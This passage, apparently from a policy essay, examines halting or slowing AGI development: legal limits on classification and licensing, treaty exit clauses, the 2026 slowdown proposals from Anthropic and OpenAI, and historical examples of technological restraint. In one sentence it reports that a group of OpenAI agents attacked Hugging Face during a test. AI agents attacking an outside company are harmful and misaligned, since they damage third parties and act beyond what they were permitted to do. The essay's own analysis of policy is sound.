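A government could also try to slow AGI development by classifying new research or by licensing AI models. Mark and Scher discuss both options, and licensing seems to them more likely to survive a legal challenge in the United States. Regulators already license aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably does not cover a model's weights. But it probably does cover the algorithms behind the model, and it protects academic research.

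Governments would have a fairly firm legal basis for controlling trained models but a much weaker one for controlling the ideas that reduce the compute needed to train them, which is a problem for a halt. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court accepted that software could be protected speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. Classification would have to pass the strict test that courts apply to orders against publication. Mark and Scher think that agencies would need new powers from Congress for either policy, and they warn that American rule-making may be too slow for AI.

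Secrecy might not work even where it was legal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Several examine Leo Szilard's attempt to persuade physicists not to publish on nuclear fission. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that rivals would stay close behind an AI project, even one with wartime security. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage the trust that governments need to cooperate. The cryptographic cases likewise suggest that secrecy might slow progress during a halt but is unlikely to stop it for decades. But fewer people would be looking for a hidden idea during a halt, and classifying results as well as methods could keep evaders from learning that a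 cheaper method existed.

### How a halt would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that named a condition under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly cover withdrawal by individual states. Finke suggests that an AI agreement should run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out how to tell whether development had become safe. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

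Finke also explains how the terms of a halt could affect how much know-how survives. Developers who expected the agreement to expire on a known date could use its last years to prepare, so they would keep their teams and archives and might buy chips in advance. A halt with no end date would give investors much less reason to pay for this, so skills would fade faster, but governments would be less willing to sign it.

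A state's right to leave also limits how long a halt would last in practice. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to finish a large data centre. He assumes that a state outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up, and that the agreement's members want to stay ahead. In an analysis he cites of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. A halt with such a clause could end within months of a political crisis, whatever had happened to algorithms or skills.

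His paper assumes a limit on training compute but no ban on research. He notes that models trained within the limit would still improve through better data and algorithms, so his proposal is closer to a slowdown than a halt. It also assumes that the major powers already regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

By late 2026 the leaders of two of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development, though not for a halt. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems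 safer. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible.

In the model, if g were 3, gaining a two-year delay by limiting compute would require developers to work with a ninth of the compute they would otherwise have had. Amodei proposed to gain this time mainly by controlling how companies use new models and how long they spend on safety.

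On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller experiments continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

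OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. It also reports that OpenAI thought the most promising basis for the thresholds was a measure of how well a model predicts text, used with other tests. The company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost".

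These measures would cause only short delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated their effects using a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research would continue, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumption that AI will soon speed up its own development.

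Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China would allow without an agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

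### Technologies that people held back from

When told that nobody can stop a technology, supporters of a halt often list technologies that people have held back. Grace's essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) gives one such list, and AI Impacts has since studied cases it calls resisted technological temptations. The table shows the public history of some of Grace's main examples.

| Technology | Form of restraint | How long it held |
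|---|---|---|
| Some early genetic engineering | Biologists agreed not to do certain experiments | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by safety rules that later loosened |
| Vaccines against group A streptococcus | American regulators banned them | 1979 to 2006, or 27 years |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Regulators approved no new reactors, and utilities cancelled many | 1978 to 2012, or 34 years |
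| Cloning people | Laws in many countries and scientific opinion | No confirmed case since Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, or 29 years |
| Editing the genes of future children | Laws and scientific guidelines | One known group of births, in China, announced in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | A treaty signed in 1972 | The Soviet Union broke it in secret until the early 1990s |

Grace's list supports the claim that a halt could last for decades without a loss of know-how, since biologists knew how to clone mammals throughout, and other countries built reactors while the United States did not. It doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace was looking for successes. Governments have also tried and failed to stop some technologies, including recreational drugs and strong encryption.

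The cases on the list are useful guides to AI only to the extent that they resemble it, and most of them offered smaller rewards. Cloning a child would give no government a military advantage and would earn a company little. A vaccine against streptococcus could save many lives, but mostly in poor countries, where it would earn its makers little. American utilities that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas instead. AI companies and governments expect gains in business, science and war, and investors are already paying for them. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest sale of its kind in history.

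For now, AI is easier to control than embryo editing because it costs more. A leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, much as a nuclear power station requires a large site and a lot of money, while a small team could edit an embryo's genes in an ordinary laboratory. Embryo editing has still stayed very rare, perhaps because the scientists who could do it wanted careers and because the Chinese researcher responsible for the 2018 births of gene-edited babies went to prison. Someone who evaded a halt on AI might have more to gain and, as algorithms improved, might need less money.

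The comparison with past restraint is least encouraging on visibility, because software research is easier to hide than a reactor, and anyone who cloned a child would have to announce it to become famous. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden from other governments for almost two decades, partly because the treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors. A large AI data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention, so the cases of long restraint suggest that a ban on giant training runs could last longer than a ban on research.

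Nuclear power is the closest match in cost and visibility, and its 34-year gap in the United States is probably the best precedent for a domestic halt. France, South Korea and later China built reactors during that gap, and the United States could tolerate this because their success did not threaten it. Few governments would be as willing to tolerate a rival with AGI.

### Whether a long halt is possible

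The company Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI systems and wants to automate all work, takes the strongest position against a halt. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), its founders Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil compare humanity to a stream that follows the easiest path down a valley. They point out that several people often make the same invention at almost the same time, and that isolated civilisations developed similar technologies. On this view, economic competition rewards anyone who adopts a new technology, so people who refuse to build an AI that can do all human work will only leave it to others.

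The history of rediscovery, including the several independent inventions of backpropagation, supports part of the argument that AGI is inevitable. But it is little help in predicting when a technology will be invented. Writing appeared in the Middle East more than two thousand years before it did in the Americas. A halt that delayed AGI by only thirty years would give the halt's supporters most of what they want, and the argument doesn't settle how long a halt could last. Mechanize's founders also have a commercial interest in people believing that automation is unavoidable.

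Several writers reply that restraint is common and does not depend on ignorance. Grace argues that people treat slowing AI as an extreme idea although they routinely slow development in medicine, energy and genetics. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts rejects the idea that only a worldwide police state could hold back AI, arguing that heavy regulation has sometimes stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society kept advancing. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because abandoned projects attract less attention than completed ones. Many more governments have considered or begun developing nuclear weapons than have kept an arsenal.

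In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, propose stricter limits. Nobody would be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international supervision, and publishing research into more powerful methods would be illegal. They accept that the methods will survive and want governments to prevent their use. They do not think the halt must be permanent, and hope it would give people time to find a safer route, perhaps by making human beings more intelligent first. Their plan and the MIRI treaty share an organisation and most of their assumptions, so neither should count as independent support for the other.

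Amodei takes a third position, that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Only the first reason concerns feasibility, and it holds only if those states would keep developing AI during a halt. Amodei supports talks with China on safety and welcomes its new channel with the United States for reporting AI incidents, which suggests he thinks some agreement is possible. A halt would severely damage Anthropic, which he leads, though he says the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

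Amodei's doubts about other governments have historical support. Hatz writes that the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she summarises, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The same may be true of AI. If one country led by several years, its rivals would have reason to see a halt as an attempt to freeze its advantage. In 2026 the American lead over China was a matter of months, so either country could expect to lose relatively little ground in a halt.

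The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether governments will come to fear AGI enough to watch one another for decades. Past cases of restraint can show that this is possible, but in most of them the participants had less to gain by cheating. If governments did fear AGI that much, the main technical threat to a long halt would be fast algorithmic progress, and nobody knows how much a research ban could slow it.

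### How long a restart would take

The restart time would depend mostly on what the halt allowed people to keep. If companies stored their chips, code and data and kept some of their staff together, they could resume within the few months that a large training run takes. If companies lost their teams but kept their archives, engineers would have to relearn how to manage very large runs, much as the F-1 team had to relearn the judgement of the engine's builders. Advanced chip-making might take five to ten years to restore, but only if nearly all of it had stopped.

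Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and closing the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build enough infrastructure to make AGI, which would give other countries time to notice and intervene. They rejected the idea because it would end existing uses of AI and make their proposed treaty harder to accept. The treaty instead leaves the chips in monitored buildings, so a government that broke it could resume development quickly. They expect inspections and the threat of enforcement to make up for this.

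Forgetting cannot create a halt, but it can help one last, because a state gains less by breaking it if restarting is slow. It would add the kind of friction that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected in nuclear rearmament. A halt designed to be easy to reverse would preserve the benefits of AI and the option of continuing, but each government would have to trust the others not to resume first.

The history of American nuclear power suggests that an industry can lose know-how unintentionally when it stops building. In 2012, regulators approved two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia, the first such approvals in 34 years. The second reactor began commercial operation in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate. The industry had lost many of its experienced suppliers and managers, although the reactors' new design would have caused delays anyway.

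Restarting AI development would differ from restarting nuclear construction because progress in computing and mathematics during the halt would make it easier. If g averaged only 1.2 during a ten-year halt, AGI would need about a sixth as much compute at the end as at the beginning. Developers might spend a year or two recovering old skills, but they could then do more with the same chips than when they stopped. The total delay could therefore be shorter than the halt plus the restart time.
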